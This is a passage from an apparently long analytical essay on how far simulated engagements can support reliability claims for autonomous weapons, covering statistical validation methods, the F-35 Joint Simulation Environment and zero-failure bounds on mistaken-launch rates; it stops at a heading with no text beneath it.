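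Thomas and Dickinson also show how easily analysts can overcount their data. Two missiles that fly the same path in the same weather will probably come into view at similar ranges, so the second detection adds little information. The researchers generated artificial data in which the true live and simulated averages were equal. An ordinary regression that treated the paired detections as independent gave a p-value of 0.0485, wrongly indicating a significant difference. A mixed model, which allows results from the same event to vary together, gave 0.21. A raid by twenty drones on the interceptor battery is likewise much closer to one trial than to twenty.

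Hit-or-miss results need a different equation, such as logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a hit changes with the conditions. In *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data*, Metts and Miller (2023) fitted one such model to live torpedo trials and another to simulated ones, and developed a test of whether the two models differ.

Live trials leave most conditions untested, so analysts often fit a statistical emulator to the simulation. The emulator is a fast approximation that predicts the simulation's output for conditions that haven't been run. As a starting point, the Department of Defense suggests at least ten simulation runs per continuous condition, multiplied by the number of combinations of any categorical conditions. A study with three continuous conditions, such as speed, altitude and rainfall, and four types of drone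 would therefore call for at least 120 runs. Analysts fit the emulator to some of the runs and check its predictions against the others. They can then check whether each live result falls within the range the emulator predicts for it. They can also find where the simulation's output is so sensitive to changes in conditions that another live trial would be worth the money.

One common emulator, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions produce similar outputs. In its usual form, the correlation between two outputs falls as e^(−r²/λ), where r is the distance between the two sets of conditions and λ controls how quickly the correlation falls. This assumption is risky for a classifier, which may fail under conditions that lie between two tested cases it handled correctly. An emulator also inherits every error in the simulation it models.

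### Sensor data as the machine perceives them

Fidelity is harder to judge for an autonomous weapon because its perception software may respond to features that no engineer would think to compare. The test of a simulated image or radar echo is whether the software reacts to it as it would to the real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a camera recording and a matching simulation that differ in image appearance, vehicle model, road markings and the representation of other road users. Any of these differences might change what a driving system does, and only an experiment on the system can show whether it does.

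For the interceptor, testers could record the sensor data from a live trial, recreate the scenes in the simulator, and run the same software on the real and simulated data. They should compare the results scene by scene. Suppose the classifier mislabels three of 100 real scenes and three of the 100 simulated copies, and the errors fall on different scenes. The error rates match, but the simulator has not reproduced the causes of the errors. A change in the weather could then make the two rates differ.

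Recorded data are not enough to judge a simulation of a moving weapon. When a missile turns, the scene in its seeker's field of view changes, and the next command depends on that scene. A small early error can therefore grow or shrink over the flight. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite evidence from driving research that tests on recorded inputs and tests with this feedback can identify different inputs as causes of failure.

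### Learned behaviour and timing

Software trained in a simulator may depend on the simulator's errors, as in the earlier case of the battery trained against drones that never turned back. One way to detect this comes from autonomous racing, where *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) describes a "performance flip", in which a controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than its rivals on a real car. A typical cause is training that exploited unrealistically smooth dynamics or perfect sensors.

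Testers could run several versions of the interceptor's software in simulation and in live trials, then compare the rankings. If version five beats version four in the simulator but loses to it on the range, the simulator is misleading, even if the average miss distance it predicts for one of them looks right. But this method needs live trials of every version, and weapon programmes rarely have enough trials even for the version they intend to field.

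A simulator can also misrepresent timing. Maghsoumi and Fallah note that simulators often assume fixed computing times, while real processors have occasional delays, and that the worst delays often determine whether a fast car stays stable. An interceptor closing on a target at 1,000 metres per second travels 10 metres during a delay of a hundredth of a second. If delays occur mainly when the battery is tracking twenty objects, comparing average delays in trials with two drones would not reveal the problem. Testers can add artificial delays in the simulator to find how long a delay makes performance collapse, then measure whether delays on the real computer ever come close to that length.

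### Average agreement and rare failures

A rare failure like the one caused by the unmodelled hills barely changes the measures described above. Suppose the simulation matches the real missile except that it omits a seeker fault that makes one real shot in 200 miss by 200 metres. If the other shots miss by 10 metres on average, the fault raises the real average by less than 1 metre, well inside a 5-metre tolerance. The KS gap is at most 0.005.

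It makes more sense to look for the mechanisms that could cause the failure and compare those directly than to tighten the tolerance on the average. For instance, testers can feed deliberately degraded signals to both the real seeker and its model. Any remaining difference between the simulated and real failure rates is validation error, which limits how far simulated engagements can lower the upper bound on the failure rate.

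### What driving and racing research has measured

Civilian researchers can run the same system in simulation and on real hardware far more often than weapon testers can, so their work is a natural place to look for measurements of the gap between simulation and reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues screened 4,195 publications and analysed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce this gap in automated driving. Of these, 94% included some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies, about a quarter, reported more than one kind of measure from a list covering sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study showing that simulated camera images are more lifelike, for example, may contain no evidence on whether the simulated car brakes in the same places as the real one.

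The review also cites findings that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that failures found in simulation may recur only partly on a physical vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, where engineers pursue faults that exist only in the simulator, from false confidence, where an overly benign simulator fails to reveal real faults. False confidence is by far the more dangerous error when testers use simulation to support a claim that mistaken launches are rare.

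The evidence from racing is more limited. Maghsoumi and Fallah compare six representative studies, all of which used real small-scale cars. They judge that four fully quantified the gap between simulation and hardware, and that only one analysed the complete chain from sensing to control. Results from small-scale cars may not transfer even to full-size vehicles.

No percentage from this research can serve as a correction factor for a weapon, because the gap between simulation and reality depends on the simulator, the software and the output measured. A camera on a public road has little in common with a radar under jamming, and drivers, unlike an enemy, do not study a car's classifier to defeat it. The list of things to check does carry over, including perception errors scene by scene, rankings of rival software versions and the longest computing delays. The numbers have to come from the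 weapon itself, and the comparisons for the F-35 fighter come closer to that than anything from a racetrack.

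## The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 is a single-seat stealth fighter with separate variants for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. A pilot decides when it fires, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but its operational testing shows in detail how the evaluation of a major weapon can come to depend on an accredited simulator. Schmidt (2024), then the director of DOT&E, told a congressional subcommittee that the evaluation included 89 mission trials in the open air and 64 in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator in Maryland. In a mission trial, pilots carry out a complete task, such as destroying an air-defence site, against an active opponent. The US government spent eight years preparing the simulator for its trials.

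### Too few modern threats on the ranges

In the open-air trials, ground transmitters called radar signal emulators imitated modern air-defence radars that testers could not otherwise obtain. The programme had to move thirteen of its sixteen emulators from Nevada to the Californian coast for just four trials of the F-35's ability to attack enemy radars electronically. The move began in August 2019, and the emulators were not all in place with updated software until April 2020. DOT&E warned in its 2019 annual report that the planned permanent split, with nine emulators in Nevada and five in California, would leave neither range with enough for some later F-35 tests.

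Even a live mission trial includes some modelling, because emulators transmit but do not shoot. Instruments on the aircraft and ranges, known as Open-Air Battle Shaping, calculate whether each simulated shot would have hit and remove "destroyed" aircraft from the fight.

The military wanted to know how the F-35 would cope with many of an advanced enemy's newest radars, missiles and fighters at once, but no test range could supply them. In 2020, DOT&E concluded that testers could adequately evaluate the aircraft only in the simulator or in actual combat with such an enemy.

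### The aircraft model, the threats and the pilots

Real pilots fly the simulated missions from cockpits at Naval Air Station Patuxent River. They control "F-35 In-A-Box", a digital model of the aircraft from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. According to DOT&E, the simulator runs the F-35's own software, so the pilots see and use what that software produces instead of a simplified imitation. Other models supply the terrain, targets, weapons and air defences. The enemy side also has cockpits and human operators.

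This makes it a virtual simulation, like the interceptor crew's simulated console but with people directing the attackers as well.

### Comparison with flight tests

The government team validated the simulator against data from F-35 flight tests. For the Navy, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, or GTRI (2022), compared the simulator and flight data for individual aircraft systems and for sensor fusion, in which the F-35's software combines data from several sensors into one picture for the pilot. Both comparisons are necessary because, even if each sensor model is accurate, a slight delay between them might make the fusion software show the pilot two aircraft instead of one.

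GTRI notes that the simulator's data were less noisy than the flight data. Some of the extra noise may come from the measuring instruments, but some may be real variation in the aircraft's performance. A simulator that omits real variation can match the average result and still make the aircraft look more consistent than it is.

*F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a recurring chapter in DOT&E's annual reports, describes the work as of October 2022. The accreditation authority rated 74% of the evidence packages on individual components as likely to pass. The team had two known faults left to fix before the trials and was concentrating on whether the models interacted correctly. DOT&E expected the remaining work to uncover more faults.

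DOT&E had also warned that, without open-air data to validate it, the simulator could mislead the officials deciding whether to buy the aircraft. But open-air flight tests could check the simulated F-35 only against the threats on the ranges, not against the dense defences the simulator was built to reproduce. For those, testers had to extrapolate from smaller battles and from components that matched the flight data.

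Outsiders cannot easily judge how closely the simulator matches real flights. In Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023), General Mark Kelly, the head of Air Combat Command, calls the simulator "very accurate", but DOT&E's annual chapters describe the validation process without giving figures for the differences.

### Six years behind schedule

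Lockheed Martin originally managed the simulation, then called Verification Simulation. In 2015 the F-35 Joint Program Office transferred it to a government team at Patuxent River and expected the team to finish in 2017. Over the next six years the schedule slipped by nearly a year per year, according to the 2021 edition of DOT&E's chapter. The programme office and the Navy had underestimated the work needed to integrate so many models and accredit the result.

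Contract problems, and then the pandemic, added to the delay. By mid-2020 the simulator was more stable, but there were still faults in how several models interacted. Fixing these faults required teams from different places to work together, but travel restrictions kept the teams apart.

The rest of the evaluation went ahead in the meantime. Formal open-air missions began in December 2018, and the last open-air trial, a missile shot delayed until a software fix was ready, took place in June 2021. In May 2021, GTRI and two other research organisations completed an independent review of the simulator project and concluded that it needed more money, more staff and stronger support. At the end of 2021 the simulator trials still had no official date.

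The approach changed in late 2022. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, reports that the joint team responsible for testing the F-35 recommended a "non-traditional" way of validating and accrediting the simulator. Members of that team joined the validation work and took on overall management of the simulator programme. AFOTEC credits them with speeding up accreditation. The arrangement made validation less independent, because the people who would use the simulator for the test were now helping to produce the evidence that it was good enough. DOT&E's separate review was therefore an important safeguard.

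By the time the simulator was ready, its results could have little effect on how many F-35s Lockheed Martin built. The company had already produced more than 900, although the programme was officially still in low-rate production. Breaking Defense reported that approval for full-rate production would probably not change the rate much.

### Accreditation with 65 open faults

On 1 September 2023, the F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator for the test "with limitations", according to the 2023 edition of DOT&E's chapter. AFOTEC gives the same date and names the same committee, while Schmidt attributes the accreditation to the services' operational test agencies. The programme office also had to certify that the simulator was ready. DOT&E made its approval of the test plan conditional on both steps, and the runs for record began only after both were complete. Pilots completed the last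 of the 64 trials on 21 September.

The simulator had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements when the trials began. They affected the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace and the models of other friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E reviewed the mitigations and judged that the testing would be adequate. Its public chapter does not list the deficiencies or identify the results they might have affected. Their number alone is a poor measure of their effect, because one badly wrong missile model could distort more trials than dozens of minor display faults.

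Of the 64 trials, 11 involved defending against enemy aircraft and 22 defending against cruise missiles. The other 31 combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences. All three variants of the F-35 took part.

### What the test report could and could not settle

DOT&E completed a classified report on the F-35 in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March. Schmidt told Congress that the testing had been adequate to evaluate the aircraft's overall capability in the planned scenarios. In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's 2024 annual report, acting director Raymond O'Toole credited the simulator with making adequate testing possible by providing realistic scenarios with dense threats that testers could not stage in the open air.

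A test can be adequate without producing a favourable result. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the report that omitted the overall conclusions. The group's analysis, *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, quotes passages that bear on how to interpret the simulated trials. None of the F-35A sorties used an aircraft that met the stealth standard, and maintenance problems made it hard to get four F-35s of the same variant into the air together.

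A simulated F-35 has the radar signature its modellers give it, and it breaks down only if they model breakdowns. If they used the specified signature, the trials would show how well a properly maintained F-35 performs, which could be better than the aircraft that squadrons actually have. Measurements of the fleet would help modellers decide which signature to use. But DOT&E complains in *F-35 Lightning II*, its chapter for fiscal 2025, that the services have made no new in-flight measurements of the aircraft's radar signature since the initial operational tests.

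### Newer software and other aircraft

The simulated F-35 was also out of date. It represented software version 30R02, which pilots had used in the open-air trials of 2018 and 2019. By September 2023, version 30R07 had been in squadrons for more than a year. DOT&E (2024) explains in a redacted annex to the test report that testers could not use the simulator for versions 30R06 and 30R07 because nobody had configured or accredited it for either version. Testers evaluated both with open-air trials alone.

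DOT&E had warned of this problem in 2020, when it criticised the programme for doing little to plan the collection of flight data needed to validate the simulator for newer software. It also worried about a decision to put the simulator under the programme's training office, because a simulator used for scored trials still needed enough fidelity to be accredited.

The next version that testers plan to evaluate in the simulator is 30R08. In its 2024 chapter, DOT&E expected accreditation in fiscal 2026. A year later, the planned accreditation date for Patuxent River had moved to early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and the schedule for accrediting both Patuxent River and a second site in Nevada ran to the summer of 2027. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one update of the aircraft model beyond version 40S03. For each missing update, testers would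 have to choose between an outdated simulated aircraft and open-air trials without the simulator's dense threats.

A joint Air Force and Navy organisation now manages the simulated environment and its threat models, while the F-35 office is still responsible for the aircraft model. Schmidt told Congress in 2024 that the simulator was expanding to other aircraft, such as the F-22 and F/A-18, for testing, tactics development and training. According to the fiscal 2025 chapter, the Air Force planned to open the Nevada site, at Nellis Air Force Base, by the end of 2025 with up to twelve F-35 cockpits and four F-22 cockpits. The F-35 cockpits would initially use the aircraft model from the 2023 trials.

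That chapter discusses only crewed aircraft and does not say whether anyone has used the simulator to test uncrewed ones. Adding an autonomous aircraft would require a new accreditation as well as a simulation model of the aircraft, because validation with human pilots does not show how autonomy software reacts to the simulated sensor data.

### Sixty-four trials and a rare failure

Sixty-four trials can reveal a lot about how the F-35 performs in conditions that testers cannot stage. Each one can show how early the pilots detected the enemy, which tactics worked and how many aircraft they lost. If the F-35s had lost most of these battles, the existence of a problem would have been clear without thousands more trials.

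Sixty-four trials are far too few to show that an error is rare. Even if all 64 were comparable and none showed the error, the upper bound on its rate would be about 4.6%. These trials covered several kinds of mission, so they were not all comparable.

Human pilots also limit how many trials testers can run. If the trials occupied the whole period from accreditation to 21 September, the team completed about three a day. At that pace, the 3,000 simulated raids imagined for the interceptor would take about two years and eight months of daily work. The team could go faster by replacing the pilots and enemy operators with software, but it would then have to validate the software's decisions too.

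An autonomous weapon avoids part of this difficulty because its software makes the decisions. The interceptor's programme office could simulate millions of raids in a few months if it left out the operator's veto or modelled it. But matching a radar model or a fused sensor picture to flight data, as the F-35 team did, would not be enough for those raids to count as evidence that mistaken launches are rare.

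## Why more simulated engagements stop lowering the failure bound

Suppose the interceptor battery completes a series of live trials without launching at a friendly aircraft. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a weapon that seldom fails would usually pass the same trials. A clean record rules out only failure rates above an upper bound, which falls slowly as testers add trials. Simulated engagements are cheap enough that testers can run enough of them to push the bound very low, but that bound applies only to the simulated battery's failure rate.

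### The bound after trials without a failure

If the battery fails in a fraction p of engagements, it gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A weapon with a failure rate above the bound p would complete n engagements without a failure less than one time in twenty. The bound therefore satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

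| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 3 in a million |

Halving the bound takes twice as many trials. A ministry that staged 64 realistic trials a year would need about 470 years to show that mistaken launches happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements, even if none occurred in the trials. One failure in 64 trials raises the bound from 4.6% to 7.2%.

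The 95% means that if testers used the formula on many weapons, the bound would be too low for at most 5% of them. The chance that a particular battery's failure rate is below 4.6% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what engineers knew about the battery before the trials.

### What the formula assumes

The formula requires independent trials. Suppose the 64 engagements took place in 16 raids with four friendly aircraft in each. If a shared condition, such as the weather or a badly set radio, decided all four outcomes in each raid, the testers effectively have 16 trials and the bound is 17%. The effective number of trials is usually between 16 and 64. Simulated runs can have the same problem if thousands of them reuse a handful of weather files.

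The trials must also be a representative sample of the conditions of use. Suppose a tenth of wartime engagements would happen near hills, and all 64 trials took place over flat land. The trials bound the failure rate over flat land at 4.6%, but the rate near hills could still be as high as 100%. The bound for the whole mix is then 0.9 × 4.6% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 14%. Testers often choose difficult conditions, which probably makes a record without failures stronger evidence of reliability than the formula implies, but the formula applies only to the mix of conditions they tested.

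Software test results are difficult to convert from one set of conditions to another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another. Engineers had no measure of how stressful an environment was for a program, so they could not use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

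A software change may restart the count. If the battery passes 40 trials, engineers correct its classifier, and it then passes 24 more, the new version has only 24 failure-free trials and a bound of 11.7%. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the earlier 40 cannot simply carry over because a fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse than the old fault it might be. If the engineers had changed only the colours on the operator's screen, they might be able to show that the change cannot affect launch decisions and so keep all 64 trials, but the claimed bound would then depend on their analysis of the code as well as on the trials.

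Repeated restarts are another problem. A weapon with a 5% failure rate has nearly a 4% chance of completing 64 trials without a failure, so a team that made useless fixes and started again after every failure would eventually record a clean series. Few programmes could afford to do this on a range, but a team could do it in an afternoon on a simulator. The team therefore needs to report its abandoned series too.

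### The classic argument about software testing

This arithmetic has a long history in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures on average. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

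Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli of NASA examined an experiment in which removing a program's faults one by one cut its failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend had continued, the last fault that needed removing would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in the testing of a command and control system, where the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one lowers the failure rate less.

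Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit using Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's initial beliefs with the test results. An observer who begins with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. By the same rule, after the battery's 64 clean engagements, the odds are roughly even that it will make a mistaken launch within the next 64.

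A limit of 1 in 10,000 engagements is far less demanding than one failure in a billion flights. No range can stage 30,000 realistic engagements, but a computer can simulate that many. Butler and Finelli considered a similar approach. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate even the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 days. This could not help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. An interceptor battery engages targets much less often, so it seems better suited to this approach. But the calculation works only if the test inputs resemble those the software will receive in service, and the battery's test inputs come from the simulator.

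### Sampling error and validation error

Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019), in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, are optimistic, suggesting that millions of parallel simulations could characterise an autonomous system more fully than real trials. They start from a RAND Corporation calculation that self-driving cars would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate a fatality rate as low as that of human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance would let analysts estimate the rate to within 20%. The zero-failure formula, which only puts an upper bound on the rate, would require about 275 million miles without a death.

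By February 2019, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had reported over 10 million miles on the road and more than 7 billion in simulation. The simulated mileage was already close to RAND's target. Coley and colleagues, who worked for the simulation company XPI and the defence contractor Thales, called for accredited simulators and statistical comparisons with real observations, rather than treating simulated and road miles as interchangeable.

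The error in a simulated estimate has two parts. Let p_R be the real failure rate, p_S the rate the simulation would show after an unlimited number of runs, and p̂_S the rate that analysts actually count. Then:

p_R − p̂_S = (p_S − p̂_S) + (p_R − p_S)

The term p_S − p̂_S is sampling error, and p_R − p_S is validation error. If the simulated battery fails once in 1,000 engagements, the typical sampling error is about 0.06 percentage points after 3,000 runs and 0.002 after 3 million. Importance sampling, which concentrates runs on conditions likely to cause failures, can achieve the same precision with fewer runs. Neither more runs nor importance sampling changes the validation error, because p_R and p_S do not depend on how many runs are made or how they are sampled.

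The Department of Defense likewise describes systematic uncertainty, which comes from constant errors, as "independent of the number of samples".

In the earlier example, hills garble friendly identification signals and cause one mistaken launch in every 200 real engagements but none in the simulation. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound on the simulated rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. After a million, it is about 1,700 times lower than the true rate. An analyst who reported either figure as a bound on the real battery's rate would be wrong, and more so after a million runs. The battery would also have a 73% chance of passing 64 live trials without revealing the problem.

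A valid guarantee from simulated runs alone therefore needs a very strong assumption. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives an upper bound on a robot's failure probability that is equivalent to the zero-failure formula when no run fails. The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator exactly represents the random behaviour the robot will encounter. If that were true, a million simulated engagements would be worth as much as a million live ones. The paper also provides bounds that allow for a difference between simulation and reality, but the user has to specify its size.

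### What paired trials can prove

Testers can try to measure that difference by giving each live trial a simulated twin, a run under the same conditions, and recording whether each battery fails. Whenever the real battery fails, its twin either fails too or succeeds, so:

P(real fails) = P(both fail) + P(real fails and twin succeeds)

Both can fail together no more often than the twin fails at all. It follows that:

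P(real fails) ≤ P(twin fails) + P(real fails and twin succeeds)

In symbols, p_R ≤ p_S + m, where m is the missed-failure rate, the probability that the real weapon fails where its simulated twin succeeds. The inequality holds for any simulator, as long as the paired trials and the other simulated runs draw on the same mix of conditions. Cases where only the twin fails can make the bound higher than necessary, but never too low.

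Now suppose the simulated battery completes a million runs without a failure, which bounds p_S at about 3 in a million. Testers also stage 64 paired trials, and both batteries succeed in every pair. With no missed failures in 64 pairs, the upper bound on m is 1 − 0.05^(1/64), or 4.6%. The combined bound on the real failure rate is 4.6% plus 0.0003%, which is no better than the bound from 64 live trials without any simulation.

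The combined bound is slightly worse than the bound from the live trials alone. Each of its two component bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so their sum is guaranteed at only 90% confidence. To restore 95%, analysts could allow a 0.1% chance of error for the simulated runs and 4.9% for the pairs. The combined bound would then be 4.60%, against 4.57% from the live trials alone. Another billion simulated runs could remove only a few millionths from that figure. Getting m down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 live trials, which is the number that simulation was supposed to replace.

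When the simulated twin never fails, every real failure is one the simulation missed. The missed-failure rate therefore equals the real failure rate, and the 64 agreements are the 64 live successes counted again.

A different formula would not lower the bound without some assumption linking the simulator to reality. A battery with a true failure rate of 4.5% would pass all 64 live trials slightly more than 5% of the time. Without that assumption, the million clean simulated runs would look the same whether the true rate was 4.5% or zero. A method that always gave a bound below 4.5% after these results would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time for that battery.

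Recent work on robots stays within this limit. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, imagine a gambler who bets against a proposed failure rate before each live trial, using a collection of simulators to choose the stake. If the proposed rate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by twenty, so testers can reject any rate against which that happens. Only live results change the gambler's money. Poor simulators can widen the interval of rates that remain, but they cannot make it invalid.

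With 30 or fewer live trials, Chen and Weng obtained intervals about 32% narrower than the methods they compared. No such gain over the zero-failure bound is possible when every trial succeeds. In that case, the largest possible bet against a failure rate p multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p) after each trial. Reaching twenty times the starting amount after n trials requires p to be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound again. The improvement is over looser methods such as Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that would give 17% after 64 clean trials. Some estimators that combine live and simulated data become more precise when the simulator predicts which live engagements will fail, but a clean record contains no failures to predict.

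### Limiting disagreement with physics and component tests

A good objection is that the analysis of paired trials allows for any kind of simulator error, when engineers already know a great deal about how the simulator might be wrong. They don't need 30,000 firings to establish that a missile obeys the laws of motion. If the simulator runs the battery's actual software, a missed failure must come from the data that reach the software, their timing, or the hardware that runs it. Engineers can test many of these possibilities separately, and the Department of Defense manual permits both part-by-part validation and extrapolation from physical laws.

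Suppose the engineers identify five mechanisms that could cause a missed failure. Then:

m ≤ m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅ + u

Here m₁ to m₅ are the probabilities of a missed failure through each known mechanism, and u is the probability of one through any other. In a laboratory, the engineers pass 100,000 friendly identification signals through the real receiver and its model and find no disagreement. The probability for that mechanism is therefore at most 4.6 in 100,000, at 99% confidence. If tests of the other four mechanisms give the same result, the five probabilities add up to at most 23 in 100,000, at 95% confidence overall. That is about 200 times lower than the limit from 64 paired trials.

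The argument succeeds only if the engineers can also show that u is tiny. The effect of hills is part of u until somebody thinks of it, and bench tests won't reveal it because the receiver is never behind a hill. A convincing case needs evidence that the list of mechanisms is complete, such as a systematic search by people who did not build the model and a record of how often live trials of similar weapons revealed something new. The bench tests must also cover the signals, temperatures and workloads the weapon will meet in service, or the 100,000 results will have the same sampling problem as trials over flat land.

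Connections between components need their own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers who calculate a system's reliability from its parts usually take the structure of the calculation from the design. They therefore assume that the parts interact as the designer intended, and miss faults in the design itself.

The hardest part is the classifier, which no physical law covers. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A tiny error in a simulated radar echo could move an aircraft's hostility score across the launch threshold. The engineers would have to show how far the remaining errors can shift the score and how often friendly aircraft come that close to the threshold. Simulation can estimate the share of close cases very precisely, but the size of the largest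 shifts depends on how the simulation differs from reality. If 64 paired trials are the only evidence, the chance of a shift larger than expected could again be 4.6%.

The argument should account for the chance that it is wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that engineers can rarely be certain of a reliability claim and should treat their confidence in it formally. Suppose the interceptor's engineers are 99% sure that its failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. If they know nothing about the remaining 1%, the worst case is that the interceptor always fails. The probability that the next engagement fails could then be about 1%, a hundred times the claimed maximum.

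Live trials are very useful at this point. Sixty-four successes rule out a battery that always fails. The most damaging possibility left is a hidden failure rate of about 1.5%, which would produce no failures in 64 trials 37% of the time. A Bayesian calculation then limits the probability of failure in the next engagement to about 1.6 in 10,000, or about 7 in 10,000 if the engineers were initially only 90% sure. These figures are averages over the engineers' beliefs, so they are not comparable with a 95% bound. They do show that a few dozen live trials can support a strong argument, even though they prove little by themselves.

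The result then depends on whether 99% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. In one of their examples, 1,000 hours of testing supports a typical life of a million hours only for someone who already essentially believed it. The answer may differ between systems. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

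### Certified limits on the simulation gap

Control engineers have tried to support this kind of argument with mathematics. They calculate a limit on the simulation gap, which is the difference between a machine's next state as predicted by a model and its actual next state. They then design a controller that stays safe despite a gap of that size.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap on real robots. They put a robot in a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its movement with a simple model's prediction. They used the largest gap among N independent observations as the limit. The confidence that at most a fraction ε of future gaps will exceed this limit is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the zero-failure formula rearranged. At 95% confidence, the limit covered at least 99.5% of gaps with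 600 observations of small mobile robots, and at least 97% with 100 observations of a four-legged robot.

The researchers simulated random disturbances up to this limit and looked for controllers that would succeed at least 99% of the time. The chosen controllers then completed 40 runs on the mobile robots and 10 on the four-legged robot without a failure. These results are encouraging, but by themselves they only bound the failure rates at 7% and 26%.

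The theorem's 99.5% also applies to a single step of the model rather than a complete run, which could last 200 steps. If large gaps occurred independently, a robot that exceeded the limit in 0.5% of steps would do so at least once in 63% of such runs. Exceeding the limit may not cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer covers what happens next. The same problem would apply to a missile that updates its course many times a second.

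Other researchers let the limit vary with the machine's position and command. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) fits a function to the gaps at sampled states, spaced so that every possible state lies within a distance ε of a sample. It then adds a margin, L × ε, for the states in between. This margin assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that a change in the state alters the gap by at most L times the size of the change. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network as the fitted function and makes the same kind of assumption.

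*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extended the 2024 method to simulators with random behaviour. In the paper's test, a controller built with the earlier method steered a simulated wheeled robot into obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The new controller's formal guarantee, which holds with a probability of 95.95%, applies to the robot's average path. An average path can avoid an obstacle that some individual runs hit, so the guarantee is weaker than a limit on the collision rate.

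Despite its name, the certified "sim-to-real" gap is between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work. They also assume Lipschitz continuity and a limit on the simulator's random variation. They consider the continuity assumption unrestrictive because engineers can estimate the constants from data. That is reasonable for a wheeled robot's position, but a launch decision jumps from "hold" to "fire" at a threshold, and a finite sample can miss the place where a classifier's output changes abruptly.

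Theorems that do cover the real machine include a term that depends on real data. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) considers a controller whose safety cost stayed below a chosen threshold in training. After deployment, its cost can exceed that threshold by at most L × ε(N), where L is again a Lipschitz constant and ε(N) is the expected error in identifying the real system from N real samples. The theorem therefore guarantees the threshold for the real machine only when that error is negligible.

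## Combining live trials with simulated ones

If live trials produce no mistaken launches, simulated runs cannot lower the upper bound on how often such launches happen unless analysts assume something about the simulator. Simulated runs can help more with quantities that vary from trial to trial, such as miss distance, detection range or the share of drones intercepted. If the simulator predicts that variation well, 64 live trials combined with simulated runs can be as informative as several hundred live trials alone. The simulator can be wrong on average, because the live trials correct a constant error.

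### Pairing live trials with simulated twins

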